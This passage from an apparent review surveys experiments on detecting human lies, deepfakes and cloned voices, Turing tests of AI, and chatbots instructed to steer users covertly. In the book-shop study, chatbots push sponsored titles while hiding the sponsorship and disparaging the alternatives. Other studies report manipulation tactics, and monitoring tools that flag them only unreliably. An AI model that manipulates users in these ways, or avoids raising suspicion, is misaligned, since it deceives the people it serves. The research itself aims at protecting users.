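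Evanoff and colleagues suggest that without a face or voice, readers had no emotional cues to make them doubt the speaker, and so fell back on believing. That seems plausible for a plea from a distressed relative, where most people would be reluctant to suspect murder from the words alone. It would apply less to a bragging scholarship applicant. The direction of the shift probably depends on what the speaker is saying and how the speaker looks while saying it. (By the researchers' own estimate, their test had low statistical power, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy.)

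*Do Not Think Carefully?* (Wu, Mei and Yan, 2019) tested something closer to an AI voice. The researchers recorded people in China describing a real or an invented trip. Judges either watched the original video or heard software read the transcript in a synthetic voice while they looked at a still photograph of the traveller. The synthetic version kept the words but removed the traveller's own tone, pauses and movements. Judges distinguished lies from truths no better with the video than with the synthetic voice. However, both groups performed at chance, with d' slightly below zero, so the comparison could not show whether a synthetic voice makes lies harder to detect. For the three recordings that most judges had classified correctly, accuracy was 71% with video and 57% with the synthetic voice, but the researchers selected those recordings after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence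 at most.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the four hardest recordings and compared video with text. Accuracy rose to 62%, but the medium again made no significant difference. Some judges saw each text twice and had two minutes to study all of it the second time. Others read it once, a paragraph at a time, without being able to go back, and then solved Sudoku puzzles before answering. The judges who could reread were right 63% of the time and the others 58%, while the equivalent change made no such difference with video. This is consistent with rereading being helpful, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the puzzles could have caused the difference instead.

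*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, found no reliable difference in accuracy between audio, transcript and full video, F(2,243) = 0.45, p = 0.64. Fourteen people each described one bad experience that had really happened to them and one that had not. The 246 judges each received eight of these statements as audio, transcript or full video. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected judges to do worst with full video, because the picture would distract them from the words, but accuracy with video was only slightly lower.

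The medium also did not change how trusting the judges were. The published averages imply that judges called between 59% and 61% of statements true in every medium. Bogaard and colleagues' result therefore counts against a large effect of medium on suspicion, at least for this kind of story. It is weaker evidence against a large effect on people's ability to tell lies from truths, because judges were right only about 49% of the time overall, and no medium can help if the statements contain no cues that people can use. The judges had also just answered questions about verbal signs of lying, which may have led them to concentrate on the words in every medium.

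The accuracy figures from the experiments that included text show how little the media have in common from one study to another:

| Experiment | Text | Audio | Silent video | Full video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evanoff and colleagues | 54.1% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, second experiment | 60.4% | not tested | not tested | 63.3% |
| George and Robb | 47% | 53% | 54% | 60% |
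| Bogaard and colleagues | 49.1% | 50.0% | not tested | 47.4% |

The order of the media in Evanoff and colleagues' results is the exact reverse of the order in George and Robb's. Three of the four experiments found no significant difference between media, and the exception used different statements in each medium. These results fit a small or absent effect of medium on how well people tell lies from truths better than they fit a reliable advantage for any medium that includes the words.

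### From human liars to AI

Unlike people who deal with an AI, these judges knew that some of the speakers were lying and had to give a verdict on each one. Bond and DePaulo accept that their figures may therefore understate how readily people believe each other in ordinary life. A voice or a face could also affect whether people become suspicious in the first place, but these experiments can't measure that because the judges already expected lies.

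Most judges also only watched. Judges who talked with the speaker themselves called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for onlookers watching someone else's conversation. The same calculation as before suggests that conversation partners caught about 37% of lies and onlookers about 49%, though the estimate for partners comes from fewer than 20 groups of judges. In experiments that compared the two roles directly, partners were more trusting (d = 0.26) but not significantly worse at telling lies from truths. Someone chatting with an AI is a partner, so the effect on trust is probably the more relevant one. It comes from taking part in a conversation, which people can also do by typing.

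The even split between lies and truths is another artificial feature, and Park and Levine's model implies that it affects accuracy. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* describes three experiments that support the model. Judges' accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages, whether they took part in the conversation or only observed it.

Nearly all the speakers were strangers to their judges. Judges who had seen a speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not, presumably because they could compare the speaker's manner with how it had been earlier. If an AI's voice doesn't change when its words mislead, this comparison won't help users, however long they have used it. Human lies were also harder to catch when the speaker had planned them, and an AI can always plan its lies.

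The transcripts were of speech, like those in Epley and Kruger's experiment, rather than messages composed in writing. All of these experiments also tested lie detection, so they don't show whether people would notice someone steering them with true statements, as in the hotel pitch.

Judges' reactions to a speaker's manner may carry over to AI better than their ability to tell from it whether the speaker is lying. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic for Deception Detection?* reports that judges who followed a simple rule directing them to informative cues did better than judges without the rule, and that seeing the speakers did not make them less accurate. The researchers then reversed the popular signs of lying, so that honest speakers looked away and liars held the viewer's gaze. This misled even some of the judges who had the rule.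 A designer can make steady eye contact an avatar's default, while a human liar has to remember to maintain it.

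## Experiments on recognising synthetic voices, faces and partners

Seeing and hearing a speaker barely helps people catch human liars, but it has helped them a good deal in catching deepfakes. Researchers test whether people can recognise a machine by mixing real recordings with synthetic ones and asking which are which, or by asking people who have talked to an unknown partner whether it was human. The results depend heavily on how good the software was, so they go out of date quickly.

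### Political speeches in text, sound and video

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of how adding audio and video to a transcript affects detection. The researchers ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. They mainly used 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump or Joe Biden, half of them genuine. To make the fakes, they wrote scripts, had voice actors read them, and used software to alter real footage so that the politicians' lips matched the words.

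In Experiment 1a, 501 people judged whether speeches were real or fake, with each speech shown in one of seven forms. They knew that half were fakes and learned the right answer after each one. They were right about 57% of transcripts, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound. Subtitles raised the figure for silent video to 69%. Accuracy ranked these formats in the same order among another 41,313 people who found the website on their own, but they were right about only 43% of transcripts.

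Those participants were looking for fakes. In Experiment 5, the researchers instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each of ten quotes, audio clips or videos of the kind they might see on social media. Three of the researchers then checked the answers for signs of suspicion.

| Medium | Correct, Experiment 1a (voice actors) | Correct, Experiment 3 (synthetic voices) | Fakes suspected, Experiment 5 | Real speeches suspected, Experiment 5 |
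| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6.0% |

The last two columns give a d' of about 0.2 for transcripts and for audio, and 1.1 for video. A synthetic voice without a picture therefore raised suspicion a little, but about equally for real and fake speeches. Video clearly helped people tell real speeches from fake ones, although about two thirds of the fake videos still drew no suspicious comment.

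In Experiment 2, a different group was asked directly about the same kind of deepfake video. They identified 72% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 14% of the real videos. Their d' was about 1.7 and their c was 0.25, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for the people in Experiment 5, who weren't asked. Much of the difference is in c, so people who aren't asked are far less ready to say they are suspicious. Some people in Experiment 5 may also have had doubts that they didn't write down. The result fits Levine's truth-default theory.

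Reminding people that deepfakes exist can also make them wrongly suspect real speeches. Some participants in Experiment 5 saw an obvious deepfake before anything else, which raised their false alarms by 6.3 percentage points. It also raised correct suspicions by 7.4 points, but that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

In Experiment 4, Groh and colleagues found that a picture can also make people more trusting. They took 16 genuine speeches and replaced the sound in some versions with an actor reading the same words. With sound alone, participants recognised the actor about 85% of the time and mistook the real politician for an actor 24% of the time. When they also saw the genuine footage, these rates fell to 75% and 16%. Calculated from these rates, discrimination (d') stayed at about 1.7, while bias (c) rose from −0.17 to 0.17. The picture made people more willing to believe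 any voice, real or fake, as the realism heuristic predicts. This could help an impostor with a flawless face and a mediocre voice.

### Flaws in synthesis and signs of lying

These results don't contradict the lie-detection experiments, though they appear to, because the two kinds of experiment test different judgements about the same recording. If a politician tells a lie at a real press conference, a judge of lies should call the recording deceptive and a judge of deepfakes should call it real. The correct answers are "truthful" and "fake" if a deepfake shows the politician saying something true.

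People judging deepfakes look for flaws left by the software or the actor, such as lips that don't quite match the sound or a voice that isn't quite Biden's. These flaws are much more common in fake clips than in real ones, so they are far better evidence of a fake than a nervous gesture is of a lie. A transcript has none of these flaws, so judges have to consider whether the politician would have said such a thing. They were right about transcripts 57% of the time, close to the 54% that Bond and DePaulo report for lies.

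The participants also knew these two speakers very well. People who hear a stranger's voice have no memory of it to compare with, so richer media would probably help them less.

The advantage of sound and video shrank as the software improved, as it should if flaws in the fakes explain it. In Experiment 2, participants identified 83% of deepfake videos with a voice actor's audio, but only 72% of those with audio from a text-to-speech program trained on the politicians' voices. Having sound instead of a transcript raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in Experiment 1a but by only 7 in Experiment 3, which used these synthetic voices throughout. Participants in Experiment 3 also no longer received feedback or knew how many speeches were fake, but accuracy on transcripts hardly changed, which suggests that the better fakes caused most of the decline.

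Experiment 3 also varied the share of fakes, showing some participants 4 fakes among 20 speeches and others 16. Those who saw 16 called speeches fake slightly less often, whether the speeches were real or not. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect so many fakes. If so, a sudden increase in deepfakes wouldn't automatically make people more suspicious.

### Voice clones since 2023

In 2023, listeners could still pick out most synthetic speech. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people on sentences in English or Mandarin, read by a woman or by software trained on her voice. Those who heard one clip at a time spotted 73% of the fakes and accepted 68% of the real recordings, a d' of about 1.1. Others heard the real and fake versions of a sentence side by side and picked the fake 86% of the time. But few people who receive a suspicious call will have a genuine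 recording of the same sentence to compare it with. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

Newer voice clones are harder to recognise as artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025) with a commercial cloning service. Listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. For a listener with no bias, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.5, half the value calculated from Mai and colleagues' figures.

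People did even worse with scam calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with human voices and some with AI ones, and average accuracy was below chance. Listeners often mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. They said they relied on hesitations, pauses, changes of tone and expressiveness, which speech software can now imitate. The below-chance accuracy suggests that these signs misled them, at least in this small set of clips. A human scammer reading from a script may well sound less expressive than such software.

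These studies used different voices, software and listeners, so the falling numbers show the trend only roughly. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%. The lowest figure it cites, 16%, is for recordings that splice real and synthetic speech together. It also cites a study in which neither replaying a clip nor spending longer on it made a significant difference, so replaying a good voice clone apparently reveals less than rereading a typed sales pitch.

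### Losing a channel

Researchers can also compare people who have access to a channel with people who don't. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people in person. Of these, 31 had no hearing loss, 15 were hard of hearing, 17 were deaf, and 17 used cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. Each watched 30 uncaptioned clips of politicians and newscasters. Fifteen clips were genuine, two had only a fake voice, four had only a fake picture, and nine had both.

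When only the voice was fake, hearing participants caught 90% of the fakes and deaf participants caught 41%. Deaf participants also rejected 33% of the genuine clips, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 41%. Their result for fake voices rests on only 34 judgements, but it has a simple explanation, since the flaws were in the audio, which they couldn't inspect. Even when they were highly confident in their judgements of these fakes, they were wrong 68% of the time.

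When both the voice and the picture were fake, all four groups caught between 84% and 87% of the fakes, so deaf participants did about as well as people who could also hear the voice. An extra channel is useful if it contains flaws that the other channels lack. A flawed voice therefore adds little when the picture already reveals the fake, but people have to rely on it when the picture is genuine.

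Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, including those with implants, were less accurate than hearing participants (76% against 88%), mainly because they rejected more genuine clips (30% against 11%). Pasternak and colleagues calculate a d' of 1.47 for them and 2.35 for hearing participants, with c values of −0.20 and 0.04. Reduced access to sound was thus associated with weaker discrimination and more suspicion, as silent video was in the lie-detection experiments.

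This comparison was not randomised, and many deaf people have long practice in watching faces and lips, so a hearing person who muted the sound might do worse. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, people who watched silent video were right only 64% of the time, though that experiment used different fakes.

Participants caught 89% of the clips with swapped faces, the highest rate for any technique. Pasternak and colleagues made these clips with the model behind Haotian AI, a package marketed to fraudsters for swapping faces in live calls. People may catch fewer swapped faces in real calls. The participants were looking for fakes and could replay the recordings, whereas someone on a live call has to keep up a conversation and may have no reason to be suspicious. The researchers also chose their software in early 2025, and fraudsters may now use newer software.

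### Turing tests by text, voice and video

Text systems now pass the Turing test, in which judges decide from a conversation whether their partner is a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants chatted with one partner for five minutes. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test on undergraduates with the later GPT-4o, the figures were 77% for the model and 71% for real humans.

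In a harder version of the test, the judge talks to both a person and an AI and decides which is human. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a personality. Its success rate dropped sharply without those instructions. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 has also passed a version of this test.

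Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, re-examined 557 pairs of text conversations from the San Diego experiment. Human judges had correctly told the AI from the person in 54.6% of them. They were right 68.5% of the time when the AI had no assigned personality, but only 39.9% of the time when it was given a paragraph of instructions to play an introverted, nerdy student steeped in internet culture. With that persona, judges picked the AI as the human more often than they picked the real person. Longer chats didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

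Passing as human was much harder for machines in speech, at least in 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech-to-speech systems. Another 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a machine. None of the systems passed the test.

| Test | What judges did | AI taken for human | Real people taken for human |
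| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, text | Chatted with one partner | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, text | Chatted with one partner | 77% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 with a personality, text | Chatted with two partners and chose one | 73% | 27% |
| Nine speech systems | Listened to recordings | 7% to 31% | 87% in English, 70% in Chinese |

GPT-4o did slightly better than real people in text tests, but by voice it fooled listeners at most 31% of the time. The tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. For example, Li and colleagues' judges only listened and couldn't ask questions. Still, the most likely reason for such a large gap is how the voice sounded. The speech systems scored close to humans for logic and memory, so their words might have passed as human, but their rhythm was mechanically regular, they misplaced stress, and they had few of the "um"s and breaths of human speech.

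Li and colleagues had already evened out the pauses between turns and discarded conversations in which the AI said it was an AI. In a real call, a long delay or such an admission would have made the systems easier to recognise.

The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues suggest that it may get harder for AI to pass as human as the public becomes used to it. The text experiments give little support for this, because Hager and colleagues report that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect on judges' accuracy. Experienced listeners may have learned what synthetic speech sounded like in 2025, in which case their advantage would last only until developers corrected its rhythm and added breaths.

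Li and colleagues finished collecting judgements in September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar speech-only test of the voice systems released since. The nearest evidence comes from video. In *Griffin*, an October 2026 announcement, the avatar company Tavus reports that 48% of participants believed they had talked to a real person after a one-minute live video call with its new model, compared with at most 2% for earlier systems, including its own. Participants did not know what they were talking to, so the test was closer to an unexpected call than a deepfake quiz would be.

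Griffin convinced a larger share of people than any of Li and colleagues' voice-only systems, even though it had to get a face, a voice and the timing of both right. The 2025 result therefore probably no longer describes the best systems. Tavus attributes the improvement to using a single model for the whole exchange, because passing it between separate programs adds delay and loses information.

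In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth sceptically describes the company as claiming that people can't tell Griffin from a real person. The 48% figure doesn't fully support that claim, because about half of the participants were not convinced. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often people accept a real human on the same kind of call. In the text tests, people accepted real humans only about 70% of the time.

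Live voice systems may also respond mainly to a speaker's words and miss the tone, another weakness that judges could exploit. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", an evaluation of four current systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. A suspicious caller could test for this weakness by saying "wonderful" in a miserable voice and seeing whether the partner notices. Interpersonal deception theory suggests that a manipulative AI might adapt to a doubtful tone, but this weakness, if real, would limit how well it could do so.

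Software may detect AI better than people do. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human in 89% of Hager and colleagues' pairs using only what each partner had written, and assigned personalities didn't reduce its accuracy. It did much worse with Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that doesn't resemble the human-like language models GPTZero was built to detect. *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with video, found that 110 people also did worse than five automatic detectors on the same 40 clips and overestimated their own ability. Software warnings would also reach people who hadn't thought to ask whether their partner was human.

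### Partners who are openly artificial

Honest businesses now use synthetic voices too, so a synthetic voice is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it used to be. Recognising a machine does not help someone who has chosen to talk to an AI, like the user in the hotel case. Watching an avatar's lips for flaws might even do harm by distracting the user from what the avatar recommends.

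## Experiments on noticing an AI's steering in text, with and without warnings

Most experiments on whether people notice an AI's steering use typed chat, so they provide a baseline for voice and avatars. If people usually miss steering in text, where they can reread every message, a voice can't make detection much worse, though it could improve it.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and had each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Software secretly picked a random fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books should have suited participants no better than the rest.

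Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: a search page listed the sponsored books first.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasive chat: the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- Subtle chat: the chatbot had the same instructions, plus orders to avoid raising suspicion and to describe all the books at similar length.
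- Labelled chat: the chatbot pushed sponsored books openly. Participants got a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.

The chat versions ran on five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within each version, the models did not differ reliably in how often people chose sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system seemed to favour.

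| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Combined detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference to what people chose or noticed. Telling the chatbot to persuade users raised the share of sponsored books chosen to 61.2%, but only 22.3% of its users reported any bias.

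The last column needs some explanation, because it mixes two abilities. A participant who reported no bias scored zero. Anyone else's score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, so naming one sponsored book and one ordinary book earned 50%. A group's average is therefore roughly the share who noticed bias multiplied by how accurately they named the books. For persuasive chat:

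0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

This score is the same for a person who sensed the steering but named the wrong book as for a person who sensed nothing. The separate figures are more informative, and they show that people mainly failed to notice the bias. In persuasive chat, more than three quarters of users reported no bias, but those who did report it were usually right about which books the chat favoured.

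About 11% of users also reported bias in the search and neutral chat versions, where there was little to notice because the only steering was the order of the books. The books they named were sponsored about as often as chance would predict in the search version and somewhat more often in neutral chat, so many of these reports were probably false alarms. If neutral chat's 10.7% is treated as the false-alarm rate and persuasive chat's 22.3% as the hit rate, d' is about 0.5, which means that users as a group had some ability to tell a persuasive chatbot from a neutral one, and c is about 1.0, which means that they were very reluctant to report bias.

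The wording of the question could have made these figures too high or too low. Carroll and colleagues' warning about leading questions applies here, but some people may have recognised a sales pitch without thinking of it as "bias".

### What the steering looked like

Salvi and colleagues used three other language models to look for persuasive techniques in the conversations, and counted a technique only when all three found it. Provably false claims were rare and appeared only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books, so being good at spotting lies would have helped very few people. Plausible claims about a book's reputation that nobody could check against the catalogue were much more common, and the difference between sponsored and other books was 43 points.

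The persuasive chatbots nearly always praised sponsored books in superlatives, and they wrote about 67 more words about each of them than about the alternatives. But the techniques that best predicted a sponsored choice were ones that made the other books look worse. The chatbots added caveats to those books or described them so flatly that they gave no reason to read them. A user on the lookout for excessive praise would have missed this. (The chatbots decided when to use each technique, so the link with people's choices may not be causal.)

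This is the same kind of imbalance as in the hotel pitch. The descriptions stayed on the screen, where anyone could compare them. Being able to reread evidently doesn't protect people much if nothing prompts them to do it, as truth-default theory would predict.

When the chatbot was told to be subtle, people noticed less, but it also persuaded less. Compared with neutral chat, persuasive chat raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and reports of bias by 12, while subtle chat raised them by only 14 and 4. Subtlety therefore reduced the chatbot's extra influence by about 60% and the extra reports by about two thirds. The subtle version is still probably more useful to a manipulator who fears exposure, because its rate of bias reports was statistically indistinguishable from neutral chat's. The subtle chatbot also didn't follow its instructions perfectly, and still wrote about 29 more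 words for sponsored books.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied people making financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI. An AI given only a hidden objective influenced decisions nearly as much as one also given established psychological strategies. The strategies did add some influence over financial decisions, where Sabour and colleagues suggest that people defer more to an AI's apparent expertise. Manipulation that doesn't depend on prescribed strategies is harder to prevent, because an inspector searching the AI's instructions for forbidden techniques would find only the hidden objective.

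An AI can also persuade people without being friendly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The most persuasive assistant was neutral in tone and didn't refer to the user's background. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made it less persuasive, and so did tailoring explanations to the user's job or hobbies. Combining the two restored some of the effect.

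One possible reason is that praise from a chatbot reminds people of sales talk, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model. If so, a warm voice might have a similar effect, contrary to the prediction from social presence theory. But a greeting with an emoji is a crude form of warmth, and tone of voice may work differently. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more than others, so this confidence doesn't seem to be a good defence.

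### Noticing without resisting

In the book experiment, users of labelled chat noticed the steering most often, but 55.5% of them still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than with persuasive chat, a difference that could be due to chance. The label didn't soften the chatbots' persuasion, and some chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

About 60% of people in this group said they had noticed no bias, despite the warning and the labels on their screens. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was arguing. They may instead have made the connection but not regarded an openly labelled advertisement as bias, in which case the 39.9% understates what they noticed.

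Whether these people were manipulated depends on the definition. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, a label disclosing the sponsorship turns much of the pitch into open persuasion, and someone who reads it and still likes the book has made a legitimate choice. But the label appeared only on the sponsored books. Users were not told that the chatbot was also disparaging the others, which seems to have been the more effective part of the pitch.

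Learning about the steering afterwards also changed few decisions. Participants could keep their chosen book or swap it for a dollar, and 37.6% of those in persuasive chat kept it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, that figure fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell by almost the same amount among people in labelled chat, which suggests they had learned little from the label. The dollar offer is a poor test of regret, though, because participants couldn't swap their book for a different one.

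Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024) in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the product it promoted.

### Warnings during the conversation

Because a manipulative chatbot can change its approach from one message to the next, two research teams built interfaces that flag individual messages as they arrive, instead of labeling the product as a whole.

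In the AI Watchdog experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and then research a work presentation about social media. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of five tactics: flattering the user, favouring one brand, claiming to have human memories, introducing a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something risky. A separate language model checked every reply, and an animated dog beside the chat could bark when the model detected something suspicious.

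The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group got no help, and two got a briefing on the five tactics before they started. The last two got no briefing, but the dog barked at suspicious messages and asked a question to make participants reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. All participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

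| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts reduced compliance by a statistically reliable amount. Half of the people without help chose the lower-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these alerts. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forces people to think. They suggest that writing a reply may take up attention people need to examine the message. However, they didn't measure attention, and the difference between the two alert groups was not statistically reliable.

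Flagging was rare in every group. Four fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who had just seen the dog bark at a message may have seen no point in flagging it themselves. But that wouldn't explain why the groups also gave similar ratings, after the conversation, of how much manipulation it had contained. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

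The tactic people flagged most often was the chatbot's claim to have human memories, such as the smell of bread, but they flagged it only 14% of the time and went along with the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and complied 77% of the time.

The 71.7% compliance without help doesn't measure the effect of manipulation alone, because people also follow ordinary advice from chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% acted on a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships. Their own compliance figure covers only decisions that followed a manipulative message, so it doesn't show how often people would have accepted the same suggestions from an honest chatbot.

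About a third of the alerts were false alarms when judged against the script. The experiment can't show whether the alerts helped people tell steering from ordinary suggestions or only made them wary of everything the chatbot suggested.

The evidence on this point is better for briefings. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite, found that teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance made them better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them generally more distrustful. But most of that research used fixed material such as social media posts, whereas a live chatbot can mix manipulative messages with helpful ones.

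### Flags that explain the motive

The other interface, DISARM, names the chatbot's possible motive as well as its tactic. To test it, Smith and colleagues had 488 people rate how true they thought various statements were, from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed one of the topics with a chatbot, sending seven to ten messages. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone toward high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

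After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted 238 of the participants with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it could serve.

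People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. These ratings are only weak evidence of what people can notice for themselves, because the interface had just told DISARM users that the chatbot was manipulative.

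The flags prompted little sceptical questioning. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from DISARM users and found no pushback in 40.5% of them. When people resisted, they mostly argued with the advice or asked for something more specific. Only 4.6% of messages challenged the chatbot's motives. People who pushed back less tended to shift further toward the chatbot's aim, but that may be because they found the chatbot convincing.

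DISARM's interface took its flags directly from the plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, an advantage no ordinary warning system would have. Working from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately on the tactics in 100 replies (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a language model barely agreed with them (κ between 0.01 and 0.11).

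AI Watchdog's classifier matched its script much better, at about 80% of replies. This is most likely because the script called for fairly blatant tactics, while Smith and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot subtler after early testers noticed the manipulation. If so, automatic warnings will be least reliable against subtle manipulation, which people most need help noticing.

Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't test for false alarms or show how flags would affect trust in an honest adviser. It also couldn't show which part of DISARM worked. The opening notice alone might have produced much of the effect, and a general warning is much easier to deliver than a message-by-message explanation, especially when the user is listening instead of reading.

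### Delivering a warning in speech

Both interfaces depend on a screen. A tag can stay under a message until the user is ready to look at it, and a "Sponsored" label stays beside a book while the user compares it with others, but a spoken label is over in a second. An assistant could repeat the label each time it mentioned the product, but users would probably tire of that. If the assistant reads out its own label, the operator also controls how it sounds. The assistant could lower its voice for the word "sponsored", as Owens and colleagues' imagined assistant does for unwelcome information.

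Warnings are also harder to time in speech. By the time monitoring software has processed enough of a recommendation to assess it, the user has heard it too. Testers of an early version of DISARM complained that the first warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the message it referred to. A spoken warning that came this early would talk over the AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard warnings that interrupted another task than warnings that arrived at a quieter moment. An alert would fit best between turns, but in a live conversation those gaps are very short, and the user is expected to speak in them.

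A warning could instead use a sense that the conversation doesn't, such as touch. Researchers have built a wearable fact-checker, Factually, that listens to speech and signals doubtful claims through touch. In a controlled experiment with this kind of monitor, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people became better at telling true claims from false ones, with no measurable increase in mental effort. However, when the monitor was wrong, it led people away from accurate information.

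A tap on the wrist can't identify a phrase or explain a motive, so it would be more like the barking dog than like DISARM. That may be enough, since the dog's dismissible alerts changed what people chose. The assistant's app could provide an explanation by showing a tagged transcript during or after the call, but this would be little help to someone who is driving or has no reason to look.

Software that reads only a transcript would also miss steering by tone of voice. For example, an assistant could describe two hotels in equally positive words but sound keen on one and bored by the other. AI Watchdog's classifier and the one that Smith and colleagues tried both worked from text. Neither team tested a spoken version of its interface, so we can only infer how well warnings would work by voice.

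### What the law requires people to be told

EU disclosure rules deal mainly with helping people recognise AI. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged.

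Under Article 50, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the circumstances. The duty applies whatever the modality, so it also covers a voice agent that phones a customer or an avatar on a video call. Providers of generative AI must also mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a form that software can detect. Listeners won't hear the mark, so it helps them only if a phone or an app checks for it.

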